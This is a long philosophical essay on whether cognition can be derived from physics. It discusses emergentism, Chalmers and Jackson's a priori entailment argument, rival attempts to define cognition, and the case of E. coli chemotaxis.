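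She also suggests that a strongly emergent power could come from a new field that appears only in sufficiently complex systems and then interacts with the known fields in the ordinary way. She cites as a precedent the weak nuclear interaction, which physicists proposed after some decaying nuclei seemed to violate conservation laws. Because a nucleus has many parts, she thinks physicists have already accepted an interaction that belongs to complex things. This is a poor precedent, because a single neutron also decays through this interaction, and so does a muon, which has no known parts.

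Wilson's best answer starts from Carroll's admission that collider data do not rule out laws that take effect only in large collections of particles. Applying those data to brains assumes that there are no such laws, which is the point in dispute. Wilson adds that nobody has ever used quantum field theory to predict what a person will do, whereas we predict each other quite well from what we know of people's beliefs and wishes. That is true, but nobody can use quantum field theory to predict how a cat will digest its food either, and few people think digestion needs new forces.

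Chalmers can avoid the objection because his laws could add experience to the world without changing how any particle moves. A defender of separate laws for cognition can hardly give the same reply, because it would mean that remembering a telephone number plays no part in dialling it.

### Not derivable from physics, but what isn't?

People who claim that cognition does not follow from physics need to say what cognition is, just as much as people who claim that it does. Both claims are about whether a conclusion follows from physics, and neither is complete until that conclusion is stated.

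Broad's archangel may be able to predict every finger movement of the woman who remembers a telephone number and dials it. Whether he can also deduce that she remembered the number depends on what remembering is. If it is storing what one has heard and later using it to guide one's actions, he apparently can, because he can trace what happened in her brain between hearing the number and dialling it. If remembering must also feel like something, he can't deduce it from the same particles, for the same reason that he can't deduce the smell of ammonia.

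Broad similarly saw no reason in principle why a non-emergent theory could not cover any behaviour that we can fully describe in terms of position, size, shape and arrangement. On his view, whether remembering is emergent therefore depends on how much of it consists of such behaviour. Hilbert and Sartenaer quote a similar condition from McLaughlin, who wrote in 1997 that mental properties "that admit of functional analysis" are not emergent. To apply this to cognition, we would have to know whether all of cognition can be analysed functionally.

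Emergentists have more to prove than their opponents. A single derivation from one good characterisation could show that some kind of memory follows from physics, but emergentists must rule out every possible derivation to show that it does not. Broad called the properties of silver chloride underivable only "so far as we know", and within a year Schrödinger had published the equation that would invalidate his example.

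Emergentists could answer that the argument about ammonia works without a definition of smell, because anyone who has smelled ammonia knows what the archangel is missing. But the argument is persuasive because most of us already think there is more to a smell than changes in the nose and nerves. People disagree about whether remembering is more than storing information and using it in the right way, so an example of remembering does not settle whether the archangel has missed something.

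### Finding the laws by observation

Emergentists might also say that they don't need to discuss derivations. If we learn trans-ordinal laws from observation, we can find out which physical systems think, write down the law and define cognition later.

This works for silver chloride because chemists can identify the properties they want to connect with its composition. They can check that it is a white solid that darkens in light and melts at about 455°C without knowing anything about atoms. To connect brain activity with cognition in the same way, researchers need to be able to tell when cognition is present. Chalmers made a similar point about consciousness in a 1998 paper on finding the brain activity that goes with it. He argued that because no instrument detects consciousness directly, researchers must begin with a principle about what counts as evidence of it, and that experiments cannot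 supply this principle because they depend on it. In practice, researchers mostly rely on what people report, as Crick and Koch did.

This may not be much of a problem for clear human cases of cognition, but it becomes one when the law is supposed to apply more widely. Researchers who disagree about whether a bacterium's chemical trace is memory will state different laws about which physical systems remember, and they cannot settle which law is right by taking more measurements of the bacterium.

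Broad said that the law about silver chloride applies only to other samples of silver chloride. A law of thinking that researchers found by studying people would likewise apply only to things of the same kind, and someone would have to decide whether that kind was human brains, all brains, or anything that stores and uses information. Physicists working from the laws that govern a system's particles can at least predict its behaviour before deciding what to call it.

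Even if known physics failed in brains, this would not by itself show that mind has its own laws. McLaughlin imagines that physicists have discovered a configurational force there, and asks why it should be a force of will and not another physical force. To find out whether it had anything to do with thinking, they would have to see when it acted. They might find it acting in people doing sums, and also in people under general anaesthetic. They would then have to decide whether the unconscious people were thinking or the force had nothing to do with thought.

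## Whether reduction needs a definition or only the ability to recognise cases

Anyone who claims that cognition follows from physics, or that it doesn't, needs a way to tell when cognition is present. Jaegwon Kim wanted a reduction to include a statement of what the thing being reduced does. Most people could not give one for remembering, but they can easily tell that a woman has remembered a telephone number if she looks it up in the morning and dials it that afternoon without checking. If recognising cases like this is enough for a reduction, the lack of an agreed definition of cognition matters much less than it seems to.

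### What a complete description would imply

*Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation* (Chalmers and Jackson, 2001) gives the fullest argument that reduction needs only the ability to recognise cases. Chalmers and Jackson argue that a complete enough description of the world implies ordinary truths such as "water boils at 100°C" and "there are many living beings". They hold that this implication is a priori, which means that someone could know, without further evidence from experience, that if the description is true then so is the ordinary truth.

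The description has four parts, which together they call PQTI:

- *P* is the complete truth about microphysics, including the fundamental laws.
- *Q* is the complete truth about conscious experience, or what it is like to be each conscious creature at each moment.
- *T* is a "that's all" clause, which adds that the world contains nothing beyond what *P* and *Q* imply.
- *I* gives the speaker's location by identifying who the speaker is and what time it is.

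*P* alone does not rule out nonphysical living things, such as angels, so it cannot imply that every living thing contains DNA. *T* excludes such things. *I* works like the "you are here" marker on a map. Suppose the oceans of one planet consist of H₂O, and those of another consist of a different liquid that looks and tastes the same. Without *I*, nobody could tell from the description which liquid they call "water". Chalmers and Jackson include *Q* because words such as "hot" and "red" seem to depend partly on how things feel or look. Including it also lets them set aside their disagreement about whether the physical truths already imply *Q*.

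The reasoning from PQTI to an ordinary truth has two stages. To show that water is boiling, someone with unlimited powers of calculation could first use *P* to work out what H₂O molecules do in a pan at 100°C. Bubbles of vapour form throughout the liquid, push back against air pressure, and rise. This only describes the molecules on a larger scale, and *Q* adds how the pan looks and feels. In the second stage, anyone who has the concept of boiling can tell from this description that the water is boiling, without a bridge principle to connect the word with the molecules. Joseph Levine also used this example, and Seeger, in *The Reductive Explanation of Boiling Water in Levine’s Explanatory Gap Argument*, notes that Levine's earlier account relied heavily on analysing concepts. Chalmers and Jackson think the deduction can work with much less analysis than people usually suppose.

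Nobody could read PQTI, so they imagine a person with a "virtual world" machine. Its computer stores *P* and does the calculations, and its headset produces the experiences described in *Q*. The user can point it at any part of the world. Even a user who started with no other knowledge of the world could find out whether a lake contains water by looking at the lake, tasting it and checking what it is made of.

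### Gettier's case

Philosophers used to define knowledge as justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published cases that persuaded most of them to abandon this definition. In one, Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford. Smith infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, although he has no idea where Brown is. Jones turns out not to own a Ford, but by chance Brown is in Barcelona. What Smith inferred is therefore true, and he was justified in believing it, yet most people who hear the story say that he did not know it.

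They can say this even though the story never uses the word "know" and they have no definition to apply. Chalmers and Jackson point out that four decades of attempts had not produced a definition of knowledge most philosophers accepted, because somebody always found a counterexample.

A narrower rule, such as that a belief inferred only from a false belief is not knowledge, might explain the verdict but not similar verdicts about other cases. Suppose a man driving through countryside full of fake barn fronts happens to look at the one real barn. Many philosophers deny that he knows he is looking at a barn, even though he infers nothing from a false belief. Chalmers and Jackson think the list of such rules is open-ended. In their view, we use our verdicts about cases to test definitions, so the verdicts can't depend on having a definition first.

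They conclude that a person who is competent with a concept can apply it to a full enough description, even if nobody can define it. On this view, someone could judge from a list of pigment molecules that the forged El Greco is well composed. She would need to understand good composition, but she wouldn't need any further facts about the canvas.

The ability to recognise cases can lead to a characterisation, though it is not one itself. Someone who considers enough cases may notice what her judgements depend on and write a summary that gets more accurate as it gets longer.

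### Block and Stalnaker's objection

Chalmers and Jackson were replying to a 1999 paper by Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker, who agree that nobody can define "water" or "life" in a way that would support these deductions. But Block and Stalnaker think scientists accept that water is H₂O for the same sort of reason they accept any other hypothesis, namely that it fits the evidence and is simpler than the alternatives.

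They imagine a world with the same microphysics as ours in which "ghost heat", a non-physical substance, has all the same effects as the motion of molecules. There would then be two kinds of heat, and the claim that heat is molecular motion would be false. We reject this possibility because it is needlessly complicated, and thinking about the word "heat" could not rule it out.

Chalmers and Jackson reply that *T* rules out ghost heat. They agree that people need considerations of simplicity to learn that PQTI is true, but deny that anyone needs them to infer the conclusion about heat from PQTI. Carruthers observes in *Reductive explanation and the 'explanatory gap'* that *T* therefore plays the role that bridge principles played for Nagel, without containing the word for what is being explained. But in the case of cognition, someone who believes that remembering has laws of its own will think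 that *T* is false, so a deduction from PQTI will not persuade her that she is wrong.

Block and Stalnaker also doubt that people's verdicts about imaginary cases come only from their concepts. If the lakes and seas turned out to contain two different liquids, we might say there were two kinds of water, as we say there are two kinds of jade. They think such verdicts depend partly on "implicit and explicit theories and general methodological principles" we have absorbed from our scientific culture.

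Chalmers and Jackson reply with an argument that applies to any such background belief, for example that the world is fairly simple. We can imagine discovering that the world is not simple, and that the sea contains dozens of similar liquids, and still say which would be water. The belief in simplicity can't justify that verdict, because it would be false in that world. At most, it may have influenced which concept of water we acquired. This is a good reply about any one belief, but it is less convincing about all our background beliefs together, because nobody could set aside everything they have learned and still apply the word "water" to anything.

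In *Physicalism and the A Priori*, Jackson adds an example from the history of chemistry. The chemists who showed that water is H₂O did not do, or need, a further experiment to show that the drinkable liquid in rivers and rain was water. They already knew enough about what "water" meant to be sure that they were studying the right liquid, even before they knew that it was H₂O. Jackson allows that this knowledge may be vague and differ somewhat between people.

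Neither side thinks chemists needed a definition of water to show that it is H2O. Block and Stalnaker emphasise the evidence for the identity, but anyone gathering that evidence must be able to tell which liquid is water.

### Whether the verdicts come from concepts alone

Polger, in *H2O, ‘Water’, and Transparent Reduction*, argues that Chalmers and Jackson have not shown where people's verdicts come from. In one of his examples, taken from Terry Horgan and David Henderson, a student learns what a pixel is while a teacher explains why one computer monitor is better than another. The student also learns other things about monitors, perhaps including that Samsung makes them. If somebody later describes a monitor to him, he can judge it without examining it, but he may be using anything he learned in that lesson, not just the meaning of "pixel".

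Polger suggests that our verdicts on Gettier's case might likewise come from theories we hold without noticing, from learned associations, or from a general ability to work out what would be true if things were different. He takes the last suggestion from Timothy Williamson, who points out that a few philosophers think Smith does know. Some of them are native English speakers, and other native speakers do not regard them as incompetent in English.

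Chalmers and Jackson could say that these philosophers have a slightly different concept of knowledge. They already allow that people can use the same word differently. For example, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used "Neptune" for whatever planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus, while his wife might have used it only for the thing her husband was looking for. But if everyone who gives an unusual verdict must have a different concept, competent people will agree by definition, so their agreement is no longer evidence that competence produces the verdict.

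Polger does not deny that people can make correct judgements about such cases. If he is right, a person with the full description could still recognise water or knowledge without a definition, but she might be relying on a theory as well as the concept. Her conclusion would then follow from the physical truths and the theory together. Chalmers and Jackson would answer that if the theory is true, PQTI implies it too.

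### Whether any science meets the standard

The philosopher Ausonio Marras argues that it is unreasonable to demand an a priori deduction, because we should not expect one from any reductive explanation in science. In his view, Kim's method is not very different from Nagel's once we understand Nagel's properly. On this account, whether anyone can explain consciousness reductively is an empirical question that conceptual analysis cannot settle.

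Kistler (2025), in *Can Reductive Explanations Be Constructed A Priori?*, supports this view with examples from several sciences. The physicists who explained heat by the motion of molecules already knew the laws of heat and built their models to fit them. They also used the concept of an ensemble, an imagined collection of many copies of the same system, which he says has no meaning for individual molecules. He finds the same pattern in explanations of simple learning. A sea slug gradually stops withdrawing its gill if someone keeps touching it harmlessly. Neuroscientists can explain this by weaker signals between particular neurons, but they are still explaining a change in how an animal responds to a stimulus, and nobody discovered that change by studying molecules first.

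Neither side thinks anyone has deduced the truths about water from microphysics. Chalmers and Jackson reply that their claim is about what follows from PQTI, however scientists came to know it. Mathematicians have sometimes believed a conjecture for years before anyone proved it, even though it followed from the axioms all along. Kistler accepts that a deduction from microphysics alone is logically possible, but he thinks those who assert it should give an argument, since no reduction in the history of science has worked that way.

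Kistler has a stronger objection to the first stage of the deduction, in which *P* yields a description of larger things. Chalmers and Jackson say that if we can't know a priori that the mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts, we can include that principle in *P*. The principle is false in relativity. A hydrogen atom has slightly less mass than a separate proton and electron, by about one part in 70 million. Physicists can correct for this, but he argues that if we keep adding laws about large things to *P*, it will no longer be a description in purely microphysical terms.

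I think he is right, and this is a problem for anyone who wants to derive everything from microphysics. However many physical laws *P* includes, somebody still has to recognise that what they describe is water. But this does not show that the derivation needs a definition.

### From water to cognition

Chalmers and Jackson defend their thesis only for truths "outside the psychological, social, and evaluative domains", which excludes cognition. In a footnote, they say they believe PQTI also implies truths about people's beliefs and desires, but that this would need a further argument. They mention adding such truths to PQTI instead, but that wouldn't help here, because if PQTI already includes what everybody remembers, we can't use it to show that remembering follows from something else.

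Gettier's case does not provide the missing argument, even though knowledge is itself a state of mind. We start with the psychological facts that Smith believes one thing, infers another and has good reasons for doing so, and we use them to reach another psychological fact, that he does not know. To derive cognition from physics, we would have to start with particles and work out that Smith believes anything at all, and Gettier's case does not show how to do that.

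Block suggested to Chalmers and Jackson that a priori connections might exist only within families of related terms, such as "bachelor" and "unmarried man". They replied that connections between families are less familiar because they require such long descriptions. Their reply may be right about the connection between particles and beliefs, but Gettier's case is no evidence that it is.

Jackson has also given a quicker argument, which Laurence and Margolis (2003) report in a footnote to *Concepts and Conceptual Analysis*. He says physicalists should agree that we could deduce all the properties of an amoeba from a physical description of it. Since they also think that people differ from amoebae only in degree, they should agree that we could deduce all the properties of people too. But if an amoeba doesn't have cognition, we could deduce all its properties without having to recognise cognition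 from a physical description, which might be harder than anything we did for the amoeba. If an amoeba does have cognition, Jackson is already assuming that we could recognise cognition from a physical description. Many people would also disagree about whether an amoeba has cognition.

Jackson recalls that Jack Smart and David Armstrong, who introduced him to physicalism in the 1960s, thought one could deduce a person's mental states from enough physical information, especially about the brain. They based this deduction on analyses of mental states, for instance in terms of what those states do. This is close to Kim's first step, and it requires a characterisation of mental states, not just an ability to recognise cases.

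In *Phenomenal, normative, and other explanatory gaps*, Mehta gives a reason to think that belief and understanding are harder cases than water. If we know that something is transparent, has no smell, fills the rivers and so on, it seems settled that it is water. But John Searle imagined a man in a room who answers messages in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding a word of them. Many people find that describing how the man produces the right answers does not settle whether there is any understanding. Mehta accepts this gap but does not conclude that understanding is non-physical. He thinks such gaps appear when a concept is so basic that having it does not tell us what else a thing must be like for the concept to apply.

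If the concept of understanding is basic in this way, someone could be fully competent with it and still be unable to work out from a physical description who understands what. The dependence claim could be true, but this way of supporting the derivation claim would fail. Remembering a telephone number seems easier, because most of us can say a good deal about what it involves. The person heard or saw the number earlier, something in her changed as a result, and because of that change she can now dial it. (People who think that remembering must also feel like something can look for the feeling in *Q*, but their deduction will not be from physics alone.)

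### Bacteria, plants and thermostats

The ability to recognise cases replaces a definition most convincingly when people who understand a word and know the same facts agree on whether it applies. Gettier's case comes fairly close to this. In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reported that American students from different cultural backgrounds judged a similar case differently, but later researchers mostly failed to replicate this result.

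The word "cognition" raises its own difficulty because it is largely a technical term. Most of us know what it is to remember or decide something, but we might reasonably leave it to cognitive scientists to say whether a bacterium has cognition. We would then be like Le Verrier's wife, who needed to know what her husband meant by "Neptune" before she could say which object it was. Chalmers and Jackson set aside cases where people rely on others for a word's meaning. Relying on experts would not help much here anyway, since they also disagree about what cognition is.

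Replacing "cognition" with a more familiar word, such as "remembering", does not remove the disagreement about which cases count. A Venus flytrap usually closes when something touches its trigger hairs twice within about twenty seconds, so the plant must keep some trace of the first touch. Some people would say that the plant remembers the touch, while others would say that remembering takes more than this. They could learn everything about the chemistry of the trace and still disagree.

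People can disagree about whether a thermostat has beliefs even when they know how it works. In a simple thermostat, a strip made of two metals bends as the room cools and switches on the heating, and there is little more to know about the mechanism. Yet in 1979 the computer scientist John McCarthy wrote that machines as simple as thermostats can have beliefs, and Searle thought this was absurd, although both men understood how thermostats work and spoke fluent English.

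Chalmers and Jackson could explain this disagreement between McCarthy and Searle in at least two ways. Either McCarthy or Searle may be wrong, since Chalmers and Jackson accept that people can misapply a concept they have not thought about carefully enough. Or McCarthy and Searle may have different concepts of belief, so that each is right about his own. Then "beliefs follow from physics" means something slightly different for each of them, and somebody might derive beliefs in McCarthy's sense without deriving them in Searle's.

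The concept of belief may also have no definite application to thermostats. Chalmers and Jackson think this kind of indefiniteness is common, and discuss "rheumatism" as a possible example. Doctors came to use the word for a group of symptoms after learning that several diseases caused them, but they might just as reasonably have kept it for the most common of those diseases. If "belief" is indefinite in the same way, a full description of a thermostat will not imply that it has beliefs or that it lacks them. This would not be a failure of physics, because there would be no further fact to deduce.

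None of these explanations casts doubt on the woman's memory of the telephone number. A derivation of her remembering it could succeed even if people never agreed about the flytrap case, just as we can be sure that Smith doesn't know where Brown is while we still disagree about the barn case.

But disputed cases make up much more of the subject for cognition than for knowledge. People rarely drive past fake barns, whereas most living things are microbes, and there are hundreds of thousands of plant species. Anyone who wants to derive cognition in general has to say which of these have it. Where competent people disagree, they would learn nothing more even from the virtual world machine. They would have to say what they mean by a word such as "remember", and so would be giving characterisations.

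## Whether anyone can say what cognition is

Many researchers have tried to define cognition. By some definitions only people and a few other animals have it, while by others every living cell does. Researchers disagree even when they understand very well how an organism works, as with a bacterium looking for food.

### What eleven researchers mean by the word

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes, one of the eleven contributors to Bayne and colleagues, divides people into cognition liberals and cognition conservatives. Liberals call a process cognitive if it handles information adaptively and researchers can usefully model it as computation. Conservatives require something more like human reasoning, with beliefs, desires and sentence-like thoughts.

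Heyes takes a liberal view of what counts as cognition, as do Richard Byrne, Jennifer Mather and Thomas Suddendorf. Mather and Suddendorf start from Neisser's textbook description of cognition, which Mather applies to octopuses even though about 60 per cent of an octopus's neurons are in its arms.

Five require more, but they differ on what. The philosopher Tim Bayne thinks cognition requires concepts. Someone who can think that a lion wants to eat her must also be able to think that she wants to eat the lion, and she must be able to think about lions when there are none around. Lars Chittka, who studies bees, requires processing that does more than track sensory input. Michael Shadlen's list begins with flexibility, and Nicky Clayton, who studies crows and their relatives, mentions problem solving that an animal can transfer to new situations.

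Barbara Webb, who studies insects and robots, gives the most exact test. She counts an animal's behavior as cognition only if the animal looks ahead, because looking ahead uses a model of the world. The animal learns what each action leads to and searches possible sequences of actions for one that reaches its goal. An animal can also store how well each action has worked in each situation and choose the best one. An animal that looks ahead can change its route as soon as it finds a path blocked, whereas one that relies on what has worked before will keep trying the blocked path for a while.

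David Brainard studies how things look, and he thinks of cognition as what he has to keep out of his experiments. He designs them so that people's memories and decisions affect the results as little as possible. Bence Ölveczky would like neuroscientists to consider giving up the word "cognition". He spent a month asking colleagues what it meant, and their answers ranged from "requires learning" to "isn't a reflex".

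Suddendorf therefore treats perception as part of cognition, while Brainard would separate the two. Heyes thinks such differences do little harm if people say which sense they mean. She says the rooks that raise the water level with stones are certainly handling information adaptively, but are no more likely to be reasoning than rats that press levers for food. If she is right, we could ask separately whether adaptive information handling and reasoning emerge from physics. That might not be enough, because people who think cognition requires more than information handling disagree about what else it requires. Webb would count a rat's planning a route through a maze as cognition, but Bayne might not.

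### Proposed marks of cognition

Some philosophers look for a "mark of the cognitive", a set of conditions that every case of cognition meets and nothing else does.

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa proposed in 2001 that cognition involves representations whose content is not borrowed. The word "milk" on a shopping list stands for milk only because people use it that way, so it borrows its content from them. A thought about milk supposedly does not borrow its content. Adams and Aizawa wanted to rule out examples like Otto, an imaginary man with a poor memory who writes addresses in a notebook and looks them up later. Andy Clark and David Chalmers had argued that the notebook is part of Otto's memory. On Adams and Aizawa's account it can't be, because the writing in it has only borrowed content.

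Allen (2017), in *On (not) defining cognition*, objects that "representation" and "non-derived content" are no better defined than "cognition". He adds that the distinction between derived and non-derived content is not an established one in the science and seems to come from introspection. Facchin (2023), in *Why can't we say what cognition is*, points out that some cognitive scientists explain behaviour without any representations. He argues that looking inside the brain will not show whether they are right, because it is easy to redescribe a mere link in a causal chain as a representation, or the reverse.

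In *The Mark of the Cognitive*, Adams and Garrison propose a different condition, which ties cognition to actions that we explain by the agent's having reasons. Elpidorou (2013) replies in *Reasoning About the Mark of the Cognitive* that the condition is too restrictive and needs more support.

Pamela Lyon starts from biology instead. Biologists can study respiration in very different creatures because they agree about what it does for an organism, and she thinks cognition lacks a definition because nobody has agreed about what it does. She and others who study "basal cognition" begin with how organisms keep themselves alive, which includes sensing food and danger, keeping track of them and acting accordingly. Brancazio and Meyer, in *Minimal Model Explanations of Cognition*, defend this as a way to study cognition without assuming any particular mechanism, or even neurons.

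The usual complaint about the biological approach is that it counts too many things as cognitive. If everything that responds usefully to its surroundings has cognition, then "cognitive" means little more than "alive". *Cognitive science meets the mark of the cognitive* (Gough, 2023) also points out that Lyon's case for including very simple organisms relies on comparing them with people. Lyon argues that similar models apply to both, and that the simple cases help to explain the human one. The approach therefore still uses human cognition as its standard of comparison, even though it was meant to start from biology.

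Other proposals use the free-energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. It describes living things as avoiding surprising sensory states, such as a fish finding itself out of water. If a model gives an observation *o* the probability *p*(*o*), its surprise is −ln *p*(*o*). An observation with a probability of one half has a surprise of about 0.7, and one with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprise of about 6.9. Free energy is

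*F* = −ln *p*(*o*) + *D*,

where *D* measures how far the organism's current estimate of what is causing the observation falls short of the best estimate its model allows. Since *D* is never negative, *F* is never less than the surprise, and an organism can keep surprise down by keeping *F* down. Expected free energy extends this idea to the future, so that an organism minimises it by choosing actions that are likely to lead to little surprise.

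Two groups have used this mathematics to reach opposite conclusions. In 2020 Andrew Corcoran and colleagues argued that true cognition requires the ability to consider situations other than the present one, such as what would happen if one acted differently. In 2021 Matthew Sims and Julian Kiverstein replied that minimising expected free energy is enough for cognition. They think *E. coli* does this when it acts in advance to keep its internal state within bounds, and that Corcoran's group makes cognition too intellectual.

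Gough objects that neither group seems to deny that the ability the other describes exists or is worth explaining. A biologist could explain how each ability arises in living things, and calling one of them "cognition" would add nothing to the explanation.

### How *E. coli* finds food

*Escherichia coli* is a rod-shaped bacterium about two thousandths of a millimetre long. It swims with several corkscrew-shaped filaments called flagella, each turned by a rotary motor in the cell's surface. When the motors turn anticlockwise (as seen from behind the cell), the filaments form a bundle and push the cell forwards. When one or more of them turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles. A typical cell runs for about a second, tumbles for about a tenth of a second, then runs again in a new, largely random direction.

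The cell can't aim at food, but it can change how long it runs before the next tumble. If it puts off tumbling while conditions are improving, its runs towards food last longer than its runs away, so it drifts towards the food.

For this to work, something in the cell must depend on whether conditions are improving. In 1972 Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland argued that a bacterium is too small to compare the concentrations at its two ends, and must compare concentrations over time instead. Allen describes their experiment on *Salmonella*, a relative of *E. coli*. They suddenly raised the concentration of an attractive chemical everywhere at once, so that no direction was better than any other. The tumbling bacteria responded to this change over time by swimming smoothly, each in whatever direction it had just been heading.

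Biochemists have since worked out how *E. coli* makes the comparison. Brancazio and Meyer cite an estimate of 8,000 receptors per cell, of five types, which pass through the cell's membrane. One type binds aspartate, an amino acid that attracts the cell. The signal travels from there to the motors as follows:

1. Inside the cell, the receptors control an enzyme called CheA. While CheA is active, it takes phosphate groups from ATP, the cell's energy supply, and passes them to a small protein called CheY.
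2. CheY carrying a phosphate group drifts to a motor, binds to it and makes it more likely to turn clockwise, so the cell tumbles. Another protein, CheZ, keeps removing the phosphate, so the signal soon fades unless CheA renews it.
3. When aspartate binds to a receptor, the receptor changes shape and CheA becomes less active. Less CheY carries phosphate, the motors keep turning anticlockwise, and the cell runs for longer.

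With only these parts, the cell would respond to the current level of aspartate. In a region with enough aspartate, it would hardly tumble and would swim straight out the other side. The comparison with the past depends on methyl groups (one carbon and three hydrogen atoms), which enzymes attach to the inner part of the receptors. Methyl groups make CheA more active, so they offset the effect of aspartate. The enzyme CheR adds them at a roughly constant rate, and the enzyme CheB removes them, mainly from active receptors.

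Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler showed in 1997 why this arrangement works so well. In a simplified version of their model, *m* is the average number of methyl groups on a receptor and *a* is how active the receptors are. Then

d*m*/d*t* = *r* − *ba*,

where *r* and *b* are constants that depend on the two enzymes. The number of methyl groups stops changing only when *a* = *r*/*b*. Since the concentration of aspartate does not appear in this result, the cell returns to its usual rate of tumbling in any steady concentration, high or low.

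Binding affects CheA within a fraction of a second, but the methyl groups take seconds or longer to adjust. Binding therefore reflects the current concentration while the methyl groups reflect a slightly earlier one, and CheA's activity depends on the difference. Experiments in the 1980s with brief pulses of attractant showed that the cell in effect compares the last second with about three seconds before it. Mutants without CheR rarely tumble, and those without CheB tumble almost constantly.

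### What the chemistry does not settle

Scientists understand few behaviours of any organism in as much detail as this one. People who accept all the chemistry still disagree about whether the behaviour is cognition.

| Proposal | What it requires | Does *E. coli*'s steering qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Lyon | Processes that serve the organism's survival | Yes |
| Sims and Kiverstein | Minimising expected free energy | Yes |
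| Corcoran and colleagues | Considering situations other than the present one | No |
| Webb | Using a model to look ahead | No |
| Adams and Garrison | Acting for reasons | No |
| Adams and Aizawa | Representations with unborrowed content | Depends on what gives a state its content |

Philosophers disagree about where content comes from, so it is unclear whether Adams and Aizawa's condition is met. Some think a state has content of its own if natural selection gave it the function of indicating something. On that theory, the methyl groups may well represent past concentrations. Others think content requires much more.

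The chemistry does help us apply some of the proposals. As far as anyone knows, nothing in the cell corresponds to what would happen if it turned left instead of right, so the cell fails Webb's test. But the chemistry doesn't determine whether we should use her test or Lyon's, or even what counts as a model. Sims and Kiverstein say that an organism can embody a model of its environment just by being well suited to it, and in that sense *E. coli* has one.

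Further discoveries may not settle the matter. Allen reports that some of the molecular machinery bacteria use to respond to their surroundings is related to the NMDA receptor, which is central to long-term potentiation in our neurons. This is a good reason to study the two together. But someone who thinks remembering takes more than keeping a trace will answer that a shared part doesn't make two things the same, since a music box and a clock can contain the same kind of spring.

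What biochemists have achieved here therefore depends on the definition of cognition. If Lyon is right, they have already explained a case of cognition in terms of ordinary chemistry, and part of it follows from the equation above. If Corcoran and his colleagues are right, biochemists have explained some effective steering but have not yet begun to explain cognition.

### Oil droplets that follow gradients

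Some oil droplets behave somewhat like bacteria. Martin Hanczyc and other chemists put oil containing oleic anhydride into strongly alkaline water. The anhydride reacts with the water at the droplet's surface to form oleic acid, which makes the surface tension uneven. Liquid then flows along the surface and circulates inside the droplet, which brings up fresh fuel and drives the droplet forwards. The droplet can follow a gradient of acidity, and droplets that do this can find the shortest path through a maze. It also tends to avoid its own trails of waste, and some researchers have called this a primitive kind of memory.

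The philosopher Patrick McGivern thinks that such droplets must have cognition if they are to help explain it in the way minimal models explain things in physics. One such model represents a fluid as particles hopping around a grid. It has far fewer particles than a real fluid has molecules, but it flows in the same way. Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argue that it explains real flow because it belongs to the same universality class as real fluids. Systems in a universality class behave alike on a large scale, whatever their small-scale details, because they share a few essential features. For fluids these are locality (each part affects only its neighbours), conservation and symmetry. The grid model really does flow, so by the same reasoning a droplet that was a minimal model of cognition would really have cognition.

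Brancazio and Meyer reply that cognition has no universality class. For the purposes of their argument, they define cognition as linking sensing to movement in a way that serves the organism's needs, and they can find no underlying features shared by everything that fits this definition. The droplets don't fit it anyway, because they avoid their waste whether or not this does them any good. A slime mould also leaves a trail and avoids it, which saves it from searching the same ground twice, but it will cross the trail when there is nowhere new to go.

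They think droplets are useful in another way, and compare them with simulated agents built by the cognitive scientist Randall Beer. One of these agents can tell circles from diamonds without manipulating internal symbols, which shows that this behaviour does not require them, whether or not the agent has cognition.

Brancazio and Meyer's case against the droplets depends on making needs part of the definition, and not everyone accepts how they apply it. Matthew Egbert has suggested that droplets may be very simple agents that act to satisfy their own needs. Brancazio and Meyer answer that when a droplet's movement helps keep it going, this is an accident.

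The bacterium's need is also harder to identify than it seems. In 1969 Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* is attracted to some chemicals that it cannot use as food. The cell responds to what its receptors bind, and this usually serves its needs because its ancestors survived by swimming towards such chemicals. No droplet has a history like that. This doesn't threaten the dependence claim, because the physical facts still determine the difference between the cell and the droplet, as long as they include facts about the past. But someone trying to derive cognition from physics would need to know that a cell's ancestry was relevant, and they could learn that only from a characterisation of cognition.

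If Brancazio and Meyer are right, no single simple model will explain cognition in general the way the grid model explains flow, and researchers will have to explain it case by case.

### Whether to keep looking

Adams and Garrison find it embarrassing that a science of cognition cannot say what cognition is. Allen thinks this is no more embarrassing than biologists' inability to define "life". Zoologists study fish without worrying that "fish" does not name a single complete branch of the evolutionary tree, and experts on marine mammals study both porpoises and polar bears. He thinks "cognition" is likewise an umbrella term. Researchers run experiments on memory, learning or decision-making, and little of their work depends on the definition of cognition.

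Akagi thinks more depends on how we define cognition than on how we define life. Biologists study viruses whether or not a definition counts them as alive. But philosophers have used marks of the cognitive, criteria for what counts as cognition, to argue that some lines of research are misguided, such as work that treats notebooks and other tools as parts of the mind. If people accepted these arguments, that research might lose its funding. He therefore recommends describing the disagreement accurately instead of trying to end it.

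Facchin argues that nobody can currently provide a mark of the cognitive, whether for the everyday idea of cognition or for a scientific category. People's everyday judgements vary too much. In a Swiss study published in 2005, for example, 44 per cent of people thought robots were genuinely intelligent and 56 per cent did not. Everyday concepts also rarely have strict conditions for what counts as an instance, as Machery argued about "life". Even a perfect definition of the everyday idea would be little help to scientists, who have already divided what we call memory into several things.

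As a scientific category, cognition ought to be defined by cognitive science, but cognitive scientists belong to rival traditions with incompatible views. Some think cognition is computation, and others deny it. Experiments have not settled this, partly because the two sides disagree about which results are relevant to cognition. Arguments have not settled it either, since even Noam Chomsky's attack on behaviourism did not persuade every behaviourist. Researchers within a single tradition can also propose conflicting criteria for cognition, as the free-energy theorists have.

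Facchin accepts that one tradition may eventually win, or that several may merge. But he points out that anyone who trusts research to settle the matter has little reason to look for a mark of the cognitive now. People who think definition and explanation develop together could agree. His argument is about the current state of the field, and it would be much weaker if one tradition began to explain far more than its rivals.

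He also says that people can explain how particular cognitive processes depend on physical ones without having a mark. For example, critics of artificial neural networks complain that the networks are too simple or too unlike brains, but do not find it mysterious that the networks' connections can store memories. As with Kim's method, though, explaining abilities one at a time does not show that cognition in general follows from physics, because nobody can say when the list of abilities is complete.

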